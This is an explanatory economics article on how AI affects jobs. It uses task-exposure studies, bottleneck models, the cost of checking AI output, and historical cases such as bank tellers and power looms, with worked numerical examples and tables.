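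A positive number under mean exposure means the group was less exposed than average. Food workers were hardly exposed, but they lost ground because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than firms that did. AI matched many of the tasks of business and financial staff, but their exposure was concentrated and their employers grew, which offset most of the loss.

The net effect was close to zero for occupations in the middle 60% of the pay range. The best-paid occupations were among the most exposed, yet they gained about 3%, largely because they tend to be at firms that use a lot of AI. Within a firm, however, mean exposure cut employment by 2.8% for occupations at the 90th percentile of pay, and concentration reduced the loss to 1.5%.

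All of these changes are relative. The study removes anything that affected every occupation in the same year, so the table would look the same whether AI had cut total employment by 5% or raised it by 5%. A growing firm may also be taking customers from its rivals, as in Restrepo's account of firms that automate. "Small net effect" therefore means that AI shifted little employment between occupations, not that it had little effect on the total number of jobs.

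The data also mostly predate generative AI. Typical uses were forecasting sales, detecting fraud and recommending products, which explains why legal work had so little exposure. Legal work would be far more exposed to a system that drafts documents. The method also counts only AI that a firm's own staff develop, so it would exclude an employee who uses a chatbot to write a report.

Hampole and colleagues expect the same economic forces to apply to generative AI, but the balance between them could change. The newest models can do many tasks, unlike a fraud detector, so they could raise an occupation's mean exposure while making that exposure less concentrated. Concentration protects a job only while some of its tasks are still hard for AI. In the two-task example, an 86% fall in the price of software for one task cuts employment by 14%. If the same improvement then reaches the other task,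 the loss grows to 44%.

### Patents and occupations since 1850

Three of the same researchers helped test the model on older technologies. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) compared the text of US patents with the tasks of census occupations from 1850 onwards. The first official US catalogue of occupational tasks dates from 1939, so they had a language model search the web and write a task list for every occupation in each decade.

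Older cases illustrate concentration. Automatic telephone exchanges could do nearly everything operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. An 1883 sewing machine patent closely matched the work of sewing machine operators in general, but only certain tasks of tailors.

A one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure lowered an occupation's employment growth over a decade by 11 to 14 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by 6 to 7 points. Concentration again offset about half of the loss, with different data and a different instrument. But employment growth also varies a great deal for other reasons, and its standard deviation over a decade is about 75%.

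The pattern does not appear between 1880 and 1920, when both effects are close to zero. Schmidt and colleagues suggest several reasons, including inconsistent census categories, mass immigration and machines that helped skilled workers instead of replacing them.

Another check is more worrying for the theory. When they allowed for how much of each occupation's work was manual and how much cognitive, the effect of mean exposure shrank a little, but the effect of concentration shrank sharply and became imprecise. Occupations with concentrated exposure may therefore have done better partly because of the kind of work they involved, rather than because their workers had other tasks to turn to.

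The study also followed age groups as they got older. Over ten years, concentration helped workers who were 16 to 25 at the start about twice as much as older workers, perhaps because young people find it easier to change what they do. But over twenty years, the oldest group benefited as much as the youngest.

Finally, Schmidt and colleagues used the model to project the effects of AI over the next decade. Technology in the twentieth century shifted employment toward occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. They expect AI to partly reverse all three trends. They assume that AI will replace people in cognitive tasks that need little experience, and that its price will fall by 14% a year, as computer prices did between 1984 and 2015. Much of the projected reversal depends on the assumption about tasks, since highly educated workers do more of the cognitive tasks.

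## Why can a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

In Hampole and colleagues' model, workers lose less when AI improves only one of their two tasks, but in the worked example they still lose. Gans and Goldfarb argue in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that workers can become more valuable when a machine takes over some of their tasks. This applies to jobs with bottleneck tasks, which limit the value of the whole output however well the worker does everything else. If AI takes over the other tasks, the worker has more time for the bottlenecks.

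### Qualities that multiply

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of production after the O-ring, the kind of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The theory calculates a product's quality by multiplying together the quality of each step in making it. Five steps at 90% quality give a product at 59% (0.9^5), and one step at zero makes the product worthless.

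Autor applied this to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb add that the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among those steps.

In the model, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker has h hours for n equally important tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The best plan is to divide the time evenly, which gives

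output before automation = (a × h ÷ n)^n

If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ (theta), the worker divides the same hours among the rest:

output after automation = θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

Output therefore rises if

θ > (a × h ÷ n) × ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

The first bracket is the quality the worker used to achieve. The factor after it is less than 1, so output can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse at its tasks than the worker was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

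### Five tasks of eight hours

Suppose a worker spends 8 hours a week on each of five tasks, each has a quality of 1, and output is the product of the five qualities. AI takes over three of the tasks at the same quality, so the worker has 20 hours for each of the other two. If quality grows in proportion to time, both reach a quality of 2.5, and output is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as high.

Assuming that quality grows in proportion to time is generous, because a report that takes twice as long is rarely twice as good. If quality grows with the square root of time instead, each task the worker still does reaches 1.58 times its original quality, and output is 2.5 times as high. Output then rises as long as AI does its three tasks at no less than 74% of the worker's original quality, compared with 54% under proportional growth.

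A better AI raises output much further. If the AI did the three tasks twice as well as the worker, output would be 20 times as high in the square-root case (2³ × 2.5). AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers, but only if the AI vastly outperforms them.

A linear exposure score adds up the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, so this job would score 60%. Eloundou and colleagues warned against reading their scores as forecasts of job loss, but many people do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that linear scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, because the scores leave out what workers do with the time AI saves them.

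Whether the score overstates displacement here depends on what customers want. The worker could keep quality the same, spend 8 hours on each of the two remaining tasks, and finish 2.5 products a week instead of one better product. If customers will neither buy more nor pay more for a better product, the employer needs only 40% of the staff, a 60% cut that matches a naive reading of the score.

The table shows what happens as AI takes over the five tasks one at a time, each at the worker's original quality. The last column gives the quality AI would need on the next task for output to rise.

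| Tasks AI does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output if quality is proportional to time | Output if quality grows with the square root | AI quality needed on the next task (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 | 1.56 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 | 2.15 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 1 | – |

An AI that works at 70% of the worker's original quality raises output if it takes over one of the five tasks, but lowers output if it then takes over a second. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb explains that the machine has to outperform a person who now spends all their time on the few tasks left. A task-by-task assessment would rate all five tasks as equally easy to automate, because they are identical.

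### Why adoption can come in bundles

Automating one task can also make it more profitable to automate another. In the proportional case, automating the first task adds 1.44 units of output and automating the second adds 2.19, because the second improvement multiplies a larger total. Suppose the software costs 1.6 units of output per task. Automating one task then loses money, but automating two adds 3.63 and costs 3.2. If AI improves gradually, the employer automates nothing until the AI's quality reaches about 95% of the worker's, and then automates two tasks at once.

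The software in this example costs more per task than the worker originally produced. If it were cheap, the employer would start with a single task.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason for bundling, which doesn't require expensive software. Suppose AI fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist checks only the report. Giving the analysis back to a person would interrupt this chain and could require another check. The employer may therefore leave the analysis to AI even if a person would do that step better.

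Demirer and colleagues combined records of AI use with ordered lists of work steps and found that the steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer steps when the exposed ones were scattered. A language model ordered some of the steps, but business processes documented by practitioners showed the same patterns. These are correlations, but they are further evidence that the share of exposed tasks is not enough to predict adoption.

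### What the worker can earn

The most an employer would pay a worker is what it would lose if the worker left. Suppose the worker's original output is worth $2,000 a week, AI costs $50 a week per task, customers pay in proportion to output, and quality grows with the square root of time spent. The values below are after the cost of AI but before wages. In every row except the first, AI does the first three tasks at the worker's original quality.

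| AI's quality on the last two tasks | Worker's week | Value with the worker | Value without the worker | Most the employer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on any task | 8 hours on each of 5 tasks | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Cannot do them | 20 hours on each of 2 tasks | $4,850 | $0 | $4,850 |
| Same as the worker's original quality | 20 hours on each of 2 tasks | $4,850 | $1,750 | $3,100 |
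| 1.5 times as good | 40 hours on 1 task | $6,508 | $4,250 | $2,258 |
| Twice as good | 40 hours on 1 task | $8,744 | $7,750 | $994 |
| 2.25 times as good | No job | $9,862 | $9,875 | $0 |

Partial automation more than doubles the maximum wage, because the product is worthless without the two tasks that only the worker can do. Actual pay may rise much less if many other people could do those tasks. Once AI can do them too, the maximum falls, even while the value of the output keeps rising. Gans also cautions in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the employer's alternative to the worker improves.

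The job can end abruptly. Suppose the worker's pay has risen to $3,000 a week. When AI matches the worker's original quality on the last two tasks, the employer makes $1,850 a week with the worker and $1,750 without, so the worker stays. If AI then gets 5% better at those tasks, the employer makes $1,955 without the worker. Automating only one of the two would leave the employer with $1,496, because it would still pay the full wage. The employer therefore automates both at once, unless the worker accepts less than $2,895 a week.

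Imas similarly argues that an employer gains more from investing in automating a job's last remaining task than one task of twenty, because only automating the last one removes the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have many tasks that depend on each other. Consultants score higher on exposure, so an exposure score would understate the risk to drivers here. A reader commenting on the essay warned that office workers may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

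The table is also based on the assumption that customers cannot replace one excellent product with several ordinary ones. That may be true of a legal defence, but it is less likely for routine reports. If customers can make that substitution, then once AI matches the worker's original quality on all five tasks, AI alone could supply the equivalent of the worker's 2.5 units for $625 a week. The worker needs $150 of AI to produce the same amount, so the maximum wage would be $475 instead of $3,100.

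Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, a blog post about the paper, concludes that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. Higher wages alone don't support that conclusion, because labour's share can fall while pay rises, as in the hundred-task example when capital grows freely. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on whether AI raises people's productivity enough to offset the small number of tasks left for them.

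### Supermarket cashiers

Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested whether relieving people of one task makes them better at another. They worked with a Singapore supermarket group that was introducing "scan-only" counters, where the cashier scans and packs the shopping but the customer pays at a machine. At ordinary counters, the cashier also takes payment.

Four stores temporarily had both kinds of counter. Over 38 days in December 2017 and May 2018, store managers rotated cashiers among the counters daily, so Gong and Png could compare each cashier's work at both. Their main analysis covered 38 cashiers and 152,246 transactions.

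The main measure was scanning speed, because cashiers scanned at both types of counter and a cashier who doesn't take payment can serve more customers even without scanning faster. Cashiers scanned 10.9% faster at scan-only counters (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 16.6%), and the slowest cashiers improved most. Faster scanning and the time saved on payment together raised customers served per hour by about 21%.

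At ordinary counters, scanning 1% faster made cashiers take about 0.66% longer to collect payment. Gong and Png interpret this as a sign that effort on one task makes the other harder. They found no evidence that cashiers got faster through practice. Customers chose their own counters, so slower customers may have preferred the ordinary ones. However, purchases were similar at both types of counter, and adjusting for purchases barely changed the result.

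The experiment supports the idea that automating one task can improve a person's work on another. It doesn't test whether the qualities of different tasks multiply. The cashiers also improved because the work took less effort, not because they had more time for each item.

Higher productivity also did not make cashiers harder to replace. Gong and Png estimated that the group might need 21% fewer cashiers. The correct figure is about 17%, because if each cashier serves 21% more customers per hour, the same number of customers requires 1 ÷ 1.21 = 83% of the staff. The group later converted all its stores, partly to raise productivity and partly to attract local workers, since the government limited its use of foreign workers.

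### How many jobs work this way?

Extra time may not improve the remaining tasks much. Seth Benzell, a host of the podcast, raised this objection with Goldfarb, using doctors as an example. If AI takes over diagnosis, a doctor with a poor bedside manner may not improve it by spending more time with patients. In the five-task example, if doubling the time spent on a task raised its quality by only 7%, output would rise by 20% instead of 150%.

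Goldfarb replied that the model is about tasks, not fixed talents, and that doctors freed from diagnosis would spend more time with patients. But he conceded that today's doctors may not be the best people for that work, and suggested that a new kind of medical professional might do it better. On this view, the remaining work becomes more important, but the people who now have the job may not benefit. An employer could also split the job among several people.

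Giving up some tasks might make workers worse at the ones they keep. In the model of *Workflows and Automation*, doing a task makes a worker better at related tasks. A lawyer who no longer reads the documents in a case may become worse at planning its strategy. Automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or no output, because workers still do some of them to stay good at the rest, but automating the remaining tasks adds more.

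Many tasks are also not bottlenecks. Suppose the values of the five tasks add up instead of multiplying, so that each originally contributes $400 of the $2,000. After AI takes over three, the worker's two are worth $632 each in the square-root case, or $1,265 together. The employer would keep the value of the three automated tasks if the worker left, so the most it would pay the worker falls from $2,000 to $1,265. When qualities multiply, that maximum rises to $4,850.

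Benzell also doubted that tasks within a job always depend on each other so strongly. Goldfarb answered that jobs probably vary a lot and that good data don't yet exist, partly because economists had focused on models in which tasks are substitutes. Gans suggests measuring how workers divide their time among tasks before and after they adopt AI, and the quality of the tasks they keep.

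## When is prompting and checking an AI quicker than doing the task?

In the five-task examples, the worker spent no time on the tasks that AI took over. In practice, someone usually has to tell the AI what to do, judge the result, correct it and fit it into the next stage of the work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, counts setup, prompting, monitoring, review, correction and waiting as part of an expert's time on a task done with AI. AI saves time only if all of this takes less time than doing the task without AI.

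### The basic condition

Suppose a task takes m minutes by hand. With AI, the worker spends p minutes on the prompt and c minutes checking the output, which is usable with probability q. If it isn't usable, the worker discards it and does the task by hand. The expected time is

p + c + (1 − q)m

which is less than m if p + c < qm. The left side is the time that every attempt costs, and the right side is the manual work that an attempt saves on average.

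If a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand, and an AI draft takes 5 minutes to prompt and 15 to check, a worker who rewrites unusable drafts by hand will spend an average of 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes per report when 70% of drafts are usable. If only 30% are usable, the average is 62 minutes, slightly longer than writing by hand. The break-even share of usable drafts is 20 ÷ 60, or one third, so the AI can save time even when most of its drafts are unusable.

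These figures are averages. At q = 0.7, seven reports in ten take 20 minutes and the other three take 80, so a worker whose report is due in an hour might prefer to write it by hand.

Starting again from scratch is also the slowest way to deal with a bad draft. If the worker can repair one in 20 minutes, AI saves time even if no draft is usable as it stands, because prompting, checking and repairing take 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 minutes. The worker could also keep prompting until a draft is usable, which takes (p + c) ÷ q minutes on average, or 29 minutes at q = 0.7. The break-even value of q is still one third. But this calculation assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful if the AI failed because it lacked information.

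The table shows where the time goes in the original version, where the worker redoes failed drafts by hand.

| Usable drafts | Minutes prompting | Minutes checking | Minutes redoing by hand | Total | Checking as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 15 | 42 | 62 | 24% |
| 70% | 5 | 15 | 18 | 38 | 39% |
| 90% | 5 | 15 | 6 | 26 | 58% |
| 100% | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 75% |
| 70%, with quicker checking | 5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 18% |
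| 90%, with quicker checking | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 31% |

As AI improves, the worker does less of the task by hand, and checking takes up a larger share of their time. If the worker still checks everything, each report takes at least 20 minutes, even with a perfect AI. Making checking quicker, for example by linking each figure to its source, saves 10 minutes per report and lowers the break-even point to one sixth.

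### Reviewing a day's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) made a similar calculation for a set of professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets out the numbers for the public subset of those tasks. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, and GPT-5, a model from 2025, needs about 4.5 minutes to produce one. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61%, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert instead has GPT-5 try again until a draft is good enough, the work is 1.39 times as fast as without AI.

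OpenAI's announcement of the same results described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent reviewing the output. Lijo points out that if the expert reviews every draft, even an instant and perfect AI could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109).

The 1.12 figure is probably too low, since some drafts that lost to the expert's work would still have been usable, and others would have needed only small repairs. The review time is also uncertain because it measures how long graders took to compare pieces of work, not how long a worker would take to check a draft before using it. Newer models produce usable drafts more often. If 90% of drafts were usable, the same formula would give 154 minutes, or 2.6 times as fast, and the expert would spend 71% of that time on review.

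### How much checking is worthwhile?

The calculations so far assume that checking takes a fixed time and catches every failure. In Lijo's model, the worker chooses how long to check, and a longer check catches more errors. Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to fix if the worker catches it while checking and 600 minutes if the worker misses it, and that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average. If an error remains, another minute of checking has roughly a one in five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. The extra minute therefore saves time on average when the chance that an error remains is above 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%.

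The best checking time is therefore

5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

or zero if the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. The worker should check for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error and for about 6 minutes if 3% do. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished reports still contain an error. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough not to check at all. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy.

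Workers who trust AI too much appear to save time but can lose it overall. A worker who believes the error rate is 3% when it is really 30% saves about 12 minutes per report, but the additional missed errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

In an experiment that Lijo re-examines, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had little consequence for them.

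Lijo also tested how trust affects an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer, accurately, that 30% of the drafts contained an error, it caught every error. When Lijo falsely told it that the rate was 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 cases and let errors through in 22.5% of the briefs. The test used one model, whose instructions stated the costs of checking and of errors, so the result is weak evidence about how people behave.

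Workers can safely stop checking only if they know the error rate is low, and they have to check to find that out. In the example above, a worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

### One check for several steps

Another way to spend less time checking is to let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of step: manual steps, which a person does without AI; augmented steps, which AI does and a person reviews; and automated steps, which AI does and whose output goes straight to the next step without review. A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one.

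If each attempt at a chain takes t minutes of prompting and checking, and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time is

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

because every step has to succeed, and the worker tries again until they all do. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often.

Suppose that a job has three steps that each take 60 minutes by hand, or 180 minutes in total, and that prompting an AI and checking its output takes 20 minutes per attempt.

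| AI's success rate on steps 1, 2 and 3 | Fastest time if a person checks every AI step | Fastest time if AI can chain steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 67 minutes | 27 minutes (AI does all three) |
| 90%, 30%, 90% | 104 minutes (a person does step 2) | 82 minutes (AI does all three) |
| 90%, 10%, 90% | 104 minutes (a person does step 2) | 104 minutes (no chain helps) |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 104 minutes (a person does step 3) | 85 minutes (AI chains steps 1 and 2) |

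In the second row, a person does step 2 faster than AI, which needs 67 minutes on average, but AI should still do the step to keep the chain unbroken. The last two rows have the same success rates in a different order, and chaining helps only when the two easy steps are next to each other. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, an article about the research, Burnham quotes co-author Peyman Shahidi as saying that one very hard step can "undermine the entire operation".

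Teaching is a more realistic example. A lecturer does background research, drafts slides and thinks up examples in one block before the lecture, so AI could do all three in a chain. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions, so there are few consecutive steps for AI to chain.

In the model, checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking a single step and catches every failure. These assumptions are optimistic, because a mistake in how AI fetched the data may be hard to spot in a finished report. In the first row of the table, the final check takes 15 minutes, and chaining stops saving time if it takes more than about 44.

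### Fixed jobs and redesigned jobs

Demirer and colleagues separate a short run, in which jobs, skills and wages are fixed, from a long run, in which firms can redesign jobs. In the short run, a firm uses AI wherever it saves time for the current worker, as in the basic condition. In the long run, the firm also considers how much skill the work needs, because more skilled workers cost more per hour.

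AI can then be worthwhile even if it is slower. In one of the paper's examples, a step takes 5 hours and requires a skill level of 5, so it costs 5 × 5 = 25. With AI, each attempt takes an hour and requires a skill level of 1, but only one attempt in eight succeeds. The step therefore takes 8 hours on average and costs 8 × 1 = 8. The firm switches to AI and hires a less skilled worker to supervise it.

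AI can also make it cheaper to combine two jobs. Suppose one step takes 4 hours and a skill level of 2, the next takes 2 hours and a skill level of 4, and handing the work over takes 5 hours of the first person's time. Each worker costs their skill level times their hours, so two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26. One person doing both steps needs both sets of skills, which add up to a level of 6, and works 6 hours, so they cost 6 × 6 = 36. If AI reduces each step to 2 hours and a skill level of 2, two people cost 18 and one person costs 16, so the firm merges the jobs.

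Changes like these happen abruptly. As AI improves, a firm's costs may barely fall for a long time, then drop quickly once a longer chain or a different set of jobs becomes the cheapest option.

### Do people use AI in chains?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which of about 18,000 O\*NET tasks people do with AI. They asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put the tasks of each of 872 occupations in the order a worker would do them.

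The average run of consecutive AI tasks was short, at 1.45 tasks, but longer than in typical random reorderings of the same tasks. A task was 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was. Tasks two places away made little or no difference once the researchers compared similar occupations or similar tasks.

They also measured how scattered each occupation's exposed tasks are. On their index, a job with five tasks, two of them exposed, scores 0.8 if those two are adjacent and 1 if they are apart. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, an increase of 0.2 in the index was associated with a 3 to 5 percentage point lower share of tasks done with AI. This result used a broad definition of exposure. With a narrower one, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

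Neighbouring tasks may simply be alike in ways that the comparisons don't account for. The records also show which tasks people brought to Claude, but not how long they spent checking the output or whether one check covered several steps. The average run was only 1.45 tasks long, so most of this use was probably one step at a time. AI agents can now carry out longer sequences, so chains may have become more common.

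### 10,000 redesigned jobs in the UK Civil Service

If checking takes up more of the time as AI improves, jobs should come to include more checking. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to redesign 10,000 UK Civil Service roles taken from job advertisements. They chose roles with high average exposure to AI that also included less exposed tasks. The model removed the tasks it judged AI could do, wrote a replacement for each and proposed further work to fill any time left over.

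The model replaced 12% of the original tasks, and 66% of the replacements were explicitly about reviewing, validating or checking AI output. Time spent on assurance, which includes such checks, rose from 8.7% to 14.5% of the working week, and administration fell from 30% to 24.6%. In 48% of the roles it changed, the replacements took at least as much time as the tasks they replaced. In the others, the redesign freed about 2.7 hours a week on average, which the model filled mostly with routine reporting and monitoring.

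These are a language model's proposals, not changes to real jobs, and no managers or civil servants checked them. The instructions also required the model to replace every task it removed, and supervising the AI that now does the old task is an obvious replacement. The hours are rough because Ledingham and colleagues estimated them from each task's position in a list, assuming that advertisements put the most time-consuming tasks first.

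Telling the model to add only work that AI could not already do well raised the share of additional tasks involving direct contact with people, such as coaching, from about 23% to 44%. An employer that wants staff to spend the time AI saves on direct contact with people may therefore have to plan for it.

### What software developers report and what the clock shows

Workers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned 246 tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers' own work to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. According to Lijo, their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

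The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and Lijo finds that the interval barely includes zero under a more cautious method for such a small group. The slowdown was 19% for a typical task but 24% when measured by total hours. These averages also don't show how often AI helped, since each developer did each task only once. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI saving time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

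Using AI may also add time after the developer has submitted the code for review. When a reviewer sent code back, developers who had been allowed to use AI spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing it, compared with 9.7 minutes for those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant.

Tools improved during 2025, and METR repeated the trial later that year. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

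AI agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the developer counts the waiting time toward both tasks, AI will seem to save less time than it does.

Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, writes most of the company's code, which leaves its engineers to direct and review the work.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much time engineers save, because someone still has to check the code. Suppose engineers spend a tenth of their time reading each other's code, and AI lets them produce 20 times as much. Reading all of it at the same speed would take two days for every working day. The engineers would have to read much faster, rely on automated tests and other AI systems for much of the checking, or leave some of the code unchecked.

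## When do saved hours become fewer jobs?

Checking uses some of the time that AI saves, but each of the 20 workers in the 40-hour example still saves six hours. Whether the employer cuts three jobs as a result depends partly on how much more its customers will buy.

### Lower prices and extra sales

In the example, AI cuts the labour behind each unit of output by 15% (6 ÷ 40). Suppose the price also falls by 15%. Sales then rise by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1%. The employer needs

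20 × 0.85^(1 − elasticity)

workers. That is about 18.4 with an elasticity of 0.5, 20 with an elasticity of 1 and 23.5 with an elasticity of 2. Extra sales make up for the saved labour only if the elasticity is at least 1. For an extreme case, Imas imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

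Labour is rarely the only cost, though. If it is half of the total and the AI is free, saving 15% of the labour lowers the price by only 7.5%. To keep everyone in work, demand then has to be about twice as elastic as it would if labour were the only cost.

| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed if the price falls by 15% | Workers needed if the price falls by 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
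| 1 | 20 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 19.9 |

An employer that keeps its price the same and takes the saving as profit needs 17 workers whatever the elasticity of demand. An employer that cuts its price usually faces more elastic demand than its industry as a whole, because it can also take customers from its rivals.

Weaving is a case of very elastic demand. During the 19th century, power looms automated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose, according to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Factories must therefore have woven more than 50 times as much cloth, though some of it replaced cloth that people had woven by hand at home. Agriculture, by contrast, employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, as the economist Luis Garicano points out in Silicon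 Continent's *The task is not the job*.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often cite bank tellers to show that automation need not reduce employment. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them much faster from the mid-1990s. By Bessen's figures, the number of tellers needed at the average urban branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent more of their time selling services, especially to small businesses.

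Those figures imply a small loss of jobs in urban branches. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks would have needed 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Econlife (2015) reports that the number of tellers nationwide rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. But total US employment grew by more than a quarter over the same years, so tellers were already becoming a smaller part of the workforce. States and Congress were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, which probably explains some of the new branches.

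The growth didn't last. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts teller employment nearly 30% below its 2010 level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online banking gave customers less reason to visit them. When banks closed branches, tellers lost the demand that had protected their jobs from cash machines.

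An article in Fortune (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, because mobile banking also created jobs for cybersecurity analysts, digital product managers and payment engineers. Those jobs count toward total employment but are less help to tellers, since tellers typically have a high school diploma and short training at the bank.

### Can the employer pool the saved time?

If sales don't grow, the employer can cut three jobs only by giving their work to the 17 people who stay. Each of the three jobs still involves 34 hours of work, or 102 hours in total, and the 17 have exactly 102 free hours to do it.

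That calculation assumes that any worker can take over another's clients and data. Suppose the 20 workers are in five separate offices of four people, and each office has to handle its own clients. Each office then frees 24 hours a week, which is less than one full-time job, so the employer can't cut any full-time posts. With two offices of ten, each office frees 60 hours a week and can cut one full-time post.

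People who take over unfamiliar work also need time to learn the background. If that makes the work take 20% longer, the 102 hours become 122, and the employer can cut only two jobs.

### Weak and strong bundles

Employers face a similar problem when they want to hand part of a job to AI. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The AI can either assist a worker who keeps both tasks, or do its task alone and leave the other to a person. Firms choose between these based on how much it costs to split the job. In the paper's terms, a job is a weak bundle if it is cheap to split and a strong bundle if it is expensive to split.

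A simple example shows the choice, though it leaves out much of their model. Suppose a customer complaint takes a worker 60 minutes, half spent finding the facts and half talking to the customer. If AI helps the worker find the facts, that part takes 15 minutes and the whole case takes 45. If AI finds the facts alone, the worker spends 30 minutes with the customer, plus the time it takes to catch up on what the AI found. Ignoring the cost of the AI, splitting the job between the AI and the worker is cheaper if catching up takes less than 15 minutes.

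| | Weak bundle (5 minutes to catch up) | Strong bundle (20 minutes to catch up) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest use of AI | Finds the facts alone | Assists the worker |
| Worker's minutes per case | 35 | 45 |
| Jobs out of 20, elasticity 0.5 | 15.3 | 17.3 |
| Jobs out of 20, elasticity 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Jobs out of 20, elasticity 2 | 34.3 | 26.7 |

The table again assumes that prices fall as much as labour costs. If demand is inelastic, more jobs disappear in the weak bundle. In Garicano and colleagues' model, AI likewise narrows a weak-bundle job and starts to substitute for workers once demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance without eliminating the role, though the firm may need fewer people to fill it. In the example, the firm still needs a person on every case but may need only 17 people instead of 20.

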